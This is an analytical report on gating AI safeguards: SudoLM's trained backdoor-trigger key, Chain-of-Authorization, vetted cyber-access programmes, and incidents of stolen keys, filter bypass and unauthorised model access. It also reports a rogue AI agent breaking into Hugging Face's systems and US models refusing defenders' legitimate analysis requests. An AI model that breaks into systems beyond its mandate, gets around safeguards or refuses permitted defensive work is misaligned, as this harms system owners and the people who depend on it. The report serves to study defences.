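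NHTSA (2023) wrote to Tesla on July 26 that it was concerned that the setting had reached customers' cars and that, now that it was public, "more drivers may attempt to activate it". It feared that drivers would become less attentive and fail to supervise Autopilot properly. The agency ordered Tesla to state how many cars had the setting, how many had it switched on, how to activate it and why Tesla had installed it in cars other than its engineers'. It also asked for reports of any crashes or near misses with the setting on. Tesla had until August 25 to answer under oath, with fines of up to $26,315 a day if it did not.

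The letter was part of a wider investigation of Autopilot that had begun in 2021. NHTSA met Tesla repeatedly from October 2023, and on December 12 Tesla filed a recall of every model with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". That fault is in the ordinary controls and is much broader than the hidden setting, so the recall is not evidence that the setting caused a crash.

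NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the agency set aside more than half of them, for example because Autopilot was off or there was too little data. It concluded from the rest that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. The agency immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

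By January 2026 Tesla had applied the remedy to 98.8% of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A company that controls the software in all its products can change them far faster than the firmware industry could replace a key. People still dispute whether the remedy was enough. In September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

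### SudoLM: a secret key trained into a model

In October 2024 a group of researchers proposed putting a secret key into a language model on purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, objected that safety training makes a model refuse everyone alike, including a licensed doctor who asks about prescription drugs. They divided what a model knows into public knowledge, which anyone may ask about, and privileged knowledge, which the model should reveal only to someone with the key. If x is a question and λ is the key, the model f should behave as follows:

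f(x) = an answer from public knowledge, or a refusal if x requires privileged knowledge

f(λ, x) = an answer from public and privileged knowledge

The key is a string of ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), chosen at random so that it means nothing and is unlikely to appear in normal text. An authorised user puts the key in the system prompt, before the question. In one example where the key was in the user's message instead, the model treated it as a jumble of foreign languages and tried to decipher it.

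The training method, direct preference optimisation, gives the model two answers to the same question and makes one more probable relative to the other. When a privileged question comes with the key, the preferred answer is a detailed one and the rejected answer is a refusal. When the same question comes without the key, the two swap places. For a question with the key, the quantity that training reduces is

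L = −log σ( β log [f_θ(y_w | λ, x) / f_ref(y_w | λ, x)] − β log [f_θ(y_l | λ, x) / f_ref(y_l | λ, x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, f_θ is the model in training, and f_ref is a fixed copy of it from before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. L falls as the model favours y_w over y_l more strongly than the copy does. For questions without the key, λ drops out of the formula.

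Training makes the model likely to give detailed answers after the ten-token key and to refuse without it. No part of the design checks the key against a stored password. Liu and colleagues call the key a backdoor trigger, the usual term for a hidden phrase that an attacker trains a model to respond to.

They tested the method on three small open-weight models from Meta. In one test, the privileged knowledge was medical, drawn from questions and doctors' answers on an online forum. The models answered or refused correctly in 99.7% to 100% of cases. With the key, the Llama 3 model scored 92.5 for the quality of its medical answers, compared with 91.8 for a version with ordinary medical training and no lock. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9.

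The other test protected facts about 20 of 200 invented authors, and accuracy ranged from 94.75% to 98.13%. Even a model with no lock would have scored 90.91%, because most of the questions were about unprotected authors.

The share of protected questions that each model wrongly answered can also be calculated from the reported figures. The smallest model, Llama 2 7B, should have answered 4,000 questions, and it answered 97.43% of them, or about 3,897. These permitted answers made up 98.26% of all its answers, so about 69 others were not permitted. It faced 400 protected questions without the key, so it wrongly answered about 17% of them. By the same calculation, the rate was about 11% for Llama 3 and 1% for Llama 2 13B. In the medical test, it was below 1% for all three models.

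Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length. The models refused every protected question. This is hard to reconcile with the leaks in the author test, but it suggests that a nearly correct key gives no access. The researchers acknowledge that their design has a single fixed key and only two levels of access, and that others could misuse the privileged information if the key leaked.

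### Chain-of-Authorization: reasoning about permission labels

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) replaces the secret with permission labels attached to users, documents and software tools. The model is trained to work out which label a question requires. For example, a user with the label "chemistry" might ask a question that requires "biology". The surrounding system writes the user's labels into the system prompt, where the user cannot directly change them.

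Before it answers, the model has to write a short check that lists the permission labels the request requires (C_req), lists those the user has (C_u) and decides whether they match. The rule is to answer if the user has every required label (C_req ⊆ C_u) and to refuse otherwise. The training examples include users with the right labels, users with the wrong ones and members of the public with none.

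Li and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on five sets of tasks, including questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy on those questions dropped only slightly for authorised users. The Llama 3.1 model answered 67.8% correctly, compared with 68.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell more on MMLU, which had 57 subject labels, from 69.5% to 62.9%.

When users had the wrong label, at most 0.27% of their requests for hazardous knowledge got past the check, even when the researchers used prompts designed to defeat it. The two larger models blocked requests from users with no label about as well. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, let through 6.54% of unlabelled requests with no attack and up to 9.12% under attack. The researchers counted any response without the word "Sorry" as a success for the attacker, so some of the responses they counted may have contained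 nothing useful.

SudoLM did much worse in the same comparison, and on one model nearly every request with a mismatched label succeeded. But Li and colleagues had adapted it to use permission labels instead of its original secret key, so the result is little evidence of how well that key works. They also trained SudoLM at a twentieth of the learning rate they used for their own method on these questions. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. When they trained their own method at twice SudoLM's rate, it failed to learn to tell authorised users from unauthorised ones.

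In another experiment, the researchers inserted a false statement into the model's written check, such as a claim that the user's permission did not match. Refusals of legitimate requests rose from 0% to 100%. The check therefore affects the answer, but the experiment covered only errors that lead to refusal, not the dangerous error of wrongly confirming that a user has permission.

### When someone copies the key

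Everyone with privileged access to a SudoLM model uses the same ten tokens, so the key does not distinguish one authorised user from another, or from someone who has stolen it. Every privileged request also contains the key, so any system that stores or forwards system prompts may end up with a copy. To revoke the key, the developer would have to train the model to ignore it, train in a new one and send the new key to every legitimate user. If the model's weights were public, existing copies would keep accepting the old key forever.

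A longer key would not help. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^10, or about 10^45, possible keys of ten tokens. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker would need on average more than 10^28 years to find the right one. Someone who has copied the key needs one attempt, whether it is ten tokens long or a thousand. If c is the chance that an outsider obtains a copy, N the number of guesses they can otherwise make, V the vocabulary size and L the key's length, their chance of getting in is

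P = c + (1 − c) × N / V^L

Increasing L shrinks the second term, which is already close to zero, and leaves c unchanged. The Clipper chip's weakness was in the second term, and a longer checksum would have fixed it.

The number of people who have the key does change c. Suppose each of 100 users independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Giving each user a separate key would not reduce the chance of a leak, but the developer could then see whose key had leaked and cancel only that one.

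Chain-of-Authorization comes closer to this because its users share no secret. An administrator can remove a label from one person's account, and that person's next request will arrive without it. Adding a new kind of label is harder, because Li and colleagues added the labels to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on them. The design also depends on who controls the system prompt, since an operator who could write the labels could grant any permission. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do the same, or remove the check with further training.

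### Checks inside and outside the model

When an ordinary program checks an account's permissions before a request reaches the model, the wording of the request doesn't affect the outcome of the check. Engineers can read the code, log each decision and revoke access by changing one entry in a list.

A rule trained into a model offers weaker assurance, because nobody can yet read the weights and confirm that the rule will hold for every input, so developers have to rely on tests. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues had about 730 test questions on hazardous knowledge, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 improper answers in a million unauthorised requests. Attackers also look for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random.

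Liu and colleagues rejected an outside check, arguing that a model that doesn't take permissions into account would mix public and privileged knowledge in its answers, so a filter would have to block too many of them. This is a real problem for knowledge stored in the weights, because something still has to judge what a question or answer is about, usually another trained model. Li and colleagues tried using a separate classifier. With three broad subjects, the Llama model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy for authorised users. With 57 subjects, it lost 14 points, about twice as much as with Chain-of-Authorization.

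For documents and tools, an outside check can be much stricter. If a program withholds a file from the model because the user has no right to see it, the model cannot reveal its contents, whatever the user types. Developers can also use a classifier to assess the subject and ordinary code to check whether the account has permission. A hosted service that relaxes its classifiers for approved accounts already works roughly this way.

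Ordinary code can be wrong too, as it was when Microsoft's startup program accepted the debug policy. An outside check will also let in anyone with a stolen API key, but the developer can cancel that key in minutes without changing the model.

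## Customers allowed weaker safeguards

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all run formal programmes through which customers can apply for weaker safeguards.

Microsoft sells AI models, including OpenAI's, through its cloud service Azure, and some customers can apply to turn off the filters around those models. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme under which its models refuse fewer requests from people who defend computer systems. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products, and has two tiers. Blue covers most defensive work, and Red covers advanced work such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access is the lowest, Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and Specialized Access has the strictest vetting.

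| | Microsoft: Azure guardrails | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Customers and partners with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Blue: adults, companies and governments. Red: organisations only | Defense: individuals on a paid plan and organisations. Higher tiers: organisations only |
| Identity check | None described beyond the business relationship | Individuals: identity verification and a physical security key. Companies: a review of the organisation | Details of the organisation and the applicant, plus a description of the work |
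| Safeguard lowered | Content filters, abuse monitoring or both | Blocks and refusals on cybersecurity requests | Classifiers that block cybersecurity requests |
| Still forbidden | Anything against Microsoft's terms and code of conduct | Data theft, spreading malware, unauthorised or destructive testing | Mass data theft, ransomware and similar work |
| Records | Abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft approves a change | Approval does not include an exemption from data storage | Stored conversations, with some exemptions |
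| How access ends | No rule given | Individuals lose it if their account security or plan falls short | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it |

### Turning off Azure's filters and monitoring

Any Azure customer can set how severe content must be before Microsoft's filters block it, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Customers use a separate form to request approval to turn off abuse monitoring, the checks Microsoft runs to detect misuse. A customer with both approvals could use a model without filters or monitoring, although the model's trained refusals would remain.

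Microsoft presumably knows customers with an account team fairly well. But a small firm without one can't apply unless it belongs to an eligible programme, however good its reasons. Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off monitoring.

### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and OpenAI invited a small set of organisations to use more permissive models.

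In April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less security work. It could help with binary reverse engineering, working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. Analysts need this to study malware because they usually don't have its source code. OpenAI first gave the model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and warned that they might not be able to use it with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI stores no requests. It was particularly wary of customers who reached its models through another company's platform, because it could see less of who they were and what they wanted.

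GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders "responsible for securing critical infrastructure", according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the model was about as capable as Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

The two tiers arrived on August 10. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, without its system-level cyber guardrails. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI measured how many advanced security requests each one completed, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) gives the results:

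- the public GPT-5.6 Sol: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red: 95%

The gap probably arose because Blue removed the classifiers around the model but left its trained refusals, whereas Red replaced the model with one trained to refuse much less. OpenAI did not design Blue for the advanced tasks in this test, so the 2% does not show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. OpenAI still trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to block particularly risky requests, such as finding weak points in live systems.

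As its models improved, OpenAI offered weaker safeguards to fewer people. In September it said only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features of its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for hacking ability. By late November, customers with Blue got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but they needed Red to get weaker safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

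Customers need a separate approval, on top of Red, to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5. OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about what a user intends, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). Customers who use the API, the interface that lets their software call the model, must also send requests from approved internet addresses. Someone who stole an API key would therefore also need access to the customer's network.

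### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company introduced three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, all three include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2, but the company adjusts the safeguards to the tier. An independent researcher with Defense Access can therefore use Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest public model, with some of its blocks relaxed. OpenAI doesn't currently offer individuals an equivalent.

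An organisation applies once, and Anthropic places it in the highest tier it qualifies for. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Some uses stay blocked for every member, including ransomware development and mass data theft, according to an announcement by Cycode, a software security company that joined the programme.

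Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it store their conversations, so that it can look for misuse and find bad actors among them. By default, a person must also be able to review what the automated checks flag. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support such reviews, so the only Bedrock customers Anthropic admits are organisations it has already exempted from data storage. They get the weaker safeguards with less oversight than ordinary members, at least until Anthropic finishes the monitoring system it is preparing for them.

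Both companies have tried to make approved accounts harder to steal. Individual Daybreak users need a hardware security key, a small device whose login secret can't be copied to another device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. This requirement lowers the chance that an outsider gets a copy of the credential.

An API key is easier to copy because it is only a string of text that a program sends with each request. Anthropic makes the API keys of Defense Access members expire every seven days, so a stolen one is useful for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, these members can no longer use API keys. As a replacement, Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's existing login system and receives a temporary credential.

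An approved customer could also pass its access on to others. OpenAI forbids members to resell access or build it into products for their own customers. Anthropic allows one exception, for firms whose staff use the model on a client's systems and give the client only the finished work, such as a report or repaired code. The firm needs separate approval for each service, and a named company officer must sign off on its security commitments. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the lower safeguards apply within the customer's own organisation only in workspaces that an administrator has chosen.

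### One analyst's request

An independent analyst who finds a suspicious program on a client's computer might ask a model what the program does and which servers it contacts. An attacker might send the same request about their own program to learn how much a defender could find out.

On OpenAI's standard service, the analyst may never get an answer. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the system around the model can block the request, slow it down or send it to a substitute model. If the request gets through, the model can still decline to help. On Anthropic's standard service, classifiers may also interrupt malware analysis.

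To get further with OpenAI, the analyst needs Daybreak Blue, which covers malware analysis:

1. The analyst takes out an eligible paid plan, turns on Advanced Account Security (a stricter login setting) and registers a hardware key.
2. The account then becomes eligible for identity verification, and the analyst submits identity details.
3. OpenAI reviews the application and may refuse it.
4. Once approved, the analyst switches Daybreak on for the request, because it is off by default.
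5. The analyst picks a model that supports Blue, such as GPT-6 Sol. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the same request would meet the standard safeguards.

The model will now probably explain the program. OpenAI says the customer terms for Trusted Access allow malware analysis that does not enable real-world harm. To write an exploit for a flaw that the malware uses, the analyst would need Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Asking for help breaking into the criminals' server would break the rules of every tier, because the analyst has no permission to test it.

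At Anthropic, the same malware request comes under Defense Access, which also covers checking whether a reported flaw is real.

Neither company can easily confirm that the file came from a client's computer. Both rely on the analyst's promise to work only on systems the analyst owns or has permission to test. Approval gives OpenAI good evidence of who is asking, but little evidence about this file.

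### Researchers who lost access

In August 2026 some approved researchers lost their OpenAI access without warning. In a thread on the company's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that they had been approved for more than a month when their access disappeared. Support staff blamed a technical problem affecting a limited number of users and told the user to reapply. The new application failed with a message that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

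Two others in the thread described much the same experience. One exchanged more than 20 messages with an automated support service and turned on extra security, but still did not learn what had changed.

OpenAI later wrote in its troubleshooting guide that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected individual accounts, adding, "This was our error." The company has not explained the fault, but the wording suggests that the process had improperly approved some accounts. If so, some people had weaker safeguards for weeks without a proper check. OpenAI promised to review new applications under its current rules but did not guarantee approval.

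Three forum posts are too few to establish how common the problem was, but they show how little an honest applicant can do about a wrong decision. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Secrecy may make the checks harder to cheat, but it also prevents legitimate researchers from correcting mistakes.

Vetting takes time as well. When OpenAI expanded the programme in April, it expected onboarding to be slow while it reviewed and verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. At Anthropic, the seven business days are a target, and customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more after approval. These delays are tolerable for a planned project, but they make access much less useful to a company that discovers a break-in today and has never applied.

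### Turning to models with no vetting

In July 2026, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open AI models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) reports that leading US models declined to analyse data from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Its co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones) everywhere need more powerful models". OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access after the incident.

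Other security specialists have made similar complaints. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* says that the restrictions, including the vetted programmes, now hinder legitimate network defenders as well as researchers who study attacks. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, uses its title phrase for the burden on defenders. It advises organisations to measure how often their models refuse and to plan how to keep control of their own operations.

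An open-weight model is a sensible backup for defenders because they can run it without anyone's approval, but attackers can run it too. Vetting can therefore only deny attackers the abilities that hosted models have and the best open-weight models lack. If open-weight models catch up on a task, restricting hosted models will do very little to stop attackers and will still inconvenience honest users.

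Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that refusals can block urgent, legitimate work. It is weaker evidence against vetting, because an approved account might have solved the problem, although the company would have needed one before it knew it would be attacked.

### Identity as a test

The case for checking identity is that a model that judges only the words of a request will refuse some defenders and help some attackers. Asking users to explain their purpose doesn't solve this, because attackers in recent breaches tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work. In April OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, and did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

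This was partly a criticism of more selective programmes. Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release. Axios quotes Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in the field.

Identity checks also help after something goes wrong. If a developer bans an anonymous attacker's account, the attacker can open another. That is harder for someone who has had to show an identity document, and the police can find them more easily. This may deter people from misusing their access.

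The main objection is that a vetter can learn little about a person's intent from their name. A criminal can have a genuine passport and no record, and an honest employee can turn dishonest after approval. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them, or 100, plan to misuse the model. If vetting stops 95% of these and wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants, it admits five attackers and refuses 990 honest people, about ten for each attacker it stops.

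If a company relaxed the check so that it wrongly refused only 2% of honest applicants but stopped only 80% of attackers, it would refuse 198 honest people and admit 20 attackers. These figures are invented, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its real error rates. But the example shows why the same programme can frustrate honest researchers and still let a few attackers in.

Besides checking identity, OpenAI and Anthropic ask what work the applicant does, keep some requests blocked and monitor what members do. Monitoring is especially important because it can reveal misuse by someone who passed every check. Microsoft's process is harder to defend on this point, since a customer can apply to remove the monitoring along with the filters.

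A second objection is that vetting favours large firms, and the programmes' rules largely support this objection. Individuals cannot apply for Red or for Anthropic's two higher tiers. In OpenAI's August test, an independent researcher with Blue would have had 2% of advanced requests completed, compared with 95% for a company with Red. An individual must also pass an identity check, whereas an employee of an approved company may need only an administrator's permission. In that case, how reliably the employee is identified depends on how carefully the employer checks.

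The case for preferring organisations is that a company can restrict access to certain networks, supervise its staff and be held to a contract. Anthropic also requires applicants to attest to security controls that someone working alone may struggle to provide. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. Individuals can seek access through both programmes for everyday defence, including malware analysis. The objection to favouring organisations is strongest for exploit research, where some independent researchers may be as skilled as any company's staff.

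Eligibility can also depend on location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. When Anthropic reviews an organisation, it considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Cryptographers writing about encryption warned that a government will demand any access that exists, and these rules address that danger. The rules may also leave an honest defender with no way to qualify because of the country they work in.

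## Stolen and shared credentials: Storm-2139 and Claude Mythos Preview

A company that vets its customers carefully can still end up serving someone else, because a hosted service checks the credential, not the person using it. Outsiders apparently got into both Microsoft's and Anthropic's services through a customer or a contractor.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys gave access to OpenAI's models on Azure, including the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, among them companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It calls the network responsible Storm-2139.

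Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia that December. The court unsealed the complaint in January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated February 27, named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The account below is mostly Microsoft's.

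An Azure API key is a string of 52 random letters and digits, too long to guess, so the thieves must have found copies. Microsoft told the court that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained every key. It was more definite in its public announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, where it wrote that members had used exposed credentials "scraped from public sources". Programmers sometimes expose a key by publishing code that still contains it.

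Microsoft had warned customers about this, advising them to replace keys regularly and to switch to its identity system, Entra ID, for live products. But keys were still the default way to log in to most Azure services, so customers who kept the default had weaker protection.

Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote software that let people with little technical skill make images on stolen accounts. Providers adapted the software and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price, and the users typed in requests for images. CyberScoop describes the business as "hacking-as-a-service", with buyers overseas. The group also got past the AI service's content filters.

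The result was thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft's complaint lists seven users and accuses four of them of making such material. The other three got in without permission but do not appear to have broken the content rules. They may just have wanted free access, since the customers whose keys they used got the bills.

The network may have been much larger than the list of defendants. After the court unsealed the case, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and one email described a server with more than 3,500 users. That figure is poor evidence because it came from an anonymous sender with a grudge, and Microsoft did not repeat it in its complaint. Microsoft told the court that the group had targeted other AI companies and that one defendant had what looked like stolen Google credentials.

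### The legal claims and the outcome

Microsoft made seven claims against the defendants:

- Computer fraud, for entering protected computers without authorisation and causing a loss of at least $5,000.
- Circumvention, under US copyright law, for getting past the measures that control access to Microsoft's software.
- Trafficking in circumvention tools, under the same law.
- False designation of origin, a trademark claim, because the images carried hidden data that named Microsoft as their source.
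- Racketeering, for running an enterprise through repeated fraud.
- Trespass to chattels, an old common-law claim for interfering with someone's property, here Microsoft's computers.
- Tortious interference, for disrupting Microsoft's contracts with its customers by using up services they had paid for.

In each of its two copyright claims, Microsoft sought $200 to $2,500 per act and alleged at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

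All seven claims concern harm to Microsoft or its customers. The celebrities in the images are not parties to the case, and Microsoft asked for nothing on their behalf. The celebrities had no contract with anyone involved and no control over how well a Pennsylvania company protected its keys.

The court quickly granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let the company seize a website the group depended on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates news of the seizure to January 10, 2025. To avoid complicating a possible criminal case, Microsoft later dropped its claims against a defendant in Illinois but kept the right to sue again. In February 2025 it said it was preparing criminal referrals in the US and abroad.

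It is unclear whether anyone was punished. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases that runs to June 2026, records the seizure of the group's domains but no judgment, arrest or sentence. It also lists arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other cases, so Microsoft would probably have included any arrests or sentences in this one. Microsoft is known to have cancelled the stolen keys and taken down part of the group's infrastructure.

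### Whether any stolen account had weaker filters

A stolen key would be most dangerous if it belonged to an Azure customer approved to turn off the filters or the monitoring. Microsoft told the court that it normally stores requests and answers for up to 30 days, but keeps none from customers who have turned monitoring off.

Microsoft's complaint does not say that any stolen key belonged to one of these customers. The case therefore shows theft of ordinary access, which is weaker evidence about bypass keys. The filters were probably on for at least some of the accounts, because otherwise the group would have had little reason to try to get past them.

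A key stolen from an exempt customer would have left the thieves with fewer filters to get past. If the customer had also turned off monitoring, Microsoft would have had no stored requests to examine when it investigated. Such a key might have been no harder to steal, since nothing in the complaint suggests that approved customers had to log in by a safer method.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

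A closer match to a stolen bypass key came in April 2026. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a security initiative, Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations could use it. They included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). The model's main protection was that Anthropic chose who could use it, so an outsider who got in would have defeated that protection without a jailbreak.

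Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a small group had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, its members gathered information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group got in partly because one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic and partly by using leaked information about the company.

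VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* gives April 7, the day of the announcement, as the reported date of first access. Jungco writes in one sentence that access came "just days after" the release, but also writes that the group had used the model since launch. If the April 7 date is right, the group had the model for two weeks before the public heard about the unauthorized access.

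Anthropic confirmed much less than the group told Bloomberg:

| | The group's account, via Bloomberg | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Used Mythos Preview regularly | Was investigating a report of unauthorised access |
| Start | April 7, the day of the announcement | No date in its quoted statement |
| Route | A member who worked for a contractor, plus leaked information | The report concerned a third-party vendor's environment |
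| Use | No cyberattacks | No comment in its quoted statement |
| Extent | Still had access when Bloomberg reported | No evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond the vendor's environment |

Some headlines went further. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* presents the access as fact, although the article qualifies it with "reportedly".

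The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of its access. A live demonstration is fairly hard to fake, so the group probably could use the model in April. This evidence does not establish when the access began or what else the members did with it. Their assurance that they had not attacked anyone matters most for judging the harm, but it is also the hardest claim for an outsider to check.

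The leak does not seem to have shocked people in the security industry. Fortune quotes one executive, David Lindner, who was not surprised by its speed. A second Fortune article (2026) focuses on the risk to defenders, who may have little time to respond now that AI can find and exploit flaws so quickly. A restricted release is meant to help by giving selected defenders a head start, but according to the group's own dates, at least one set of outsiders gained access on the same day as the defenders.

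### The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Anthropic's suppliers caused another security problem for it six months later. On October 26, 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body, had founded the company only months before.

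Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to find and report security flaws. Its agents got in through third-party software of the kind companies use for administration, sales and personnel. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Neither company has named the software.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s report. Anthropic said the intruders did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the model weights.

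The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American business and said it had looked at as little data as possible. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Both have a commercial interest in their version. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has at least three federal agencies as clients, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

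The headline figure comes from Cathedral, which says its agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to the suppliers' products. Both statements can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful attempt.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the *Post*'s request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he also said almost every company struggles with the risk from outside software connected to its systems.

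Anthropic's monitoring worked reasonably well. It flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. The company then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. In April, by contrast, the Discord group said it still had access after two weeks. One possible reason is that Anthropic can watch its own business systems more closely than a contractor's.

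Nobody in the October case is known to have obtained a credential for a model with weaker safeguards, so the intrusion is only indirect evidence about bypasses. The account records are the main worry, because a thief who wants a privileged credential first has to find out who has one, and a developer's sales records are a sensible place to look. It is not public whether the records Cathedral reached would have revealed who held such credentials.

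### Why the weakest holder matters most

Storm-2139 needed only one customer who had been careless with a key, and it found several, so it did not have to break into Microsoft. The Discord group says it started from a contractor. Cathedral gave up on Anthropic's software and went through a supplier's instead.

This is how security works whenever many parties hold access to the same thing. If c_1 is the cost of stealing access from the first holder, c_2 from the second and so on, an attacker who can compare them will pay

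cost of attack = min(c_1, c_2, …, c_n)

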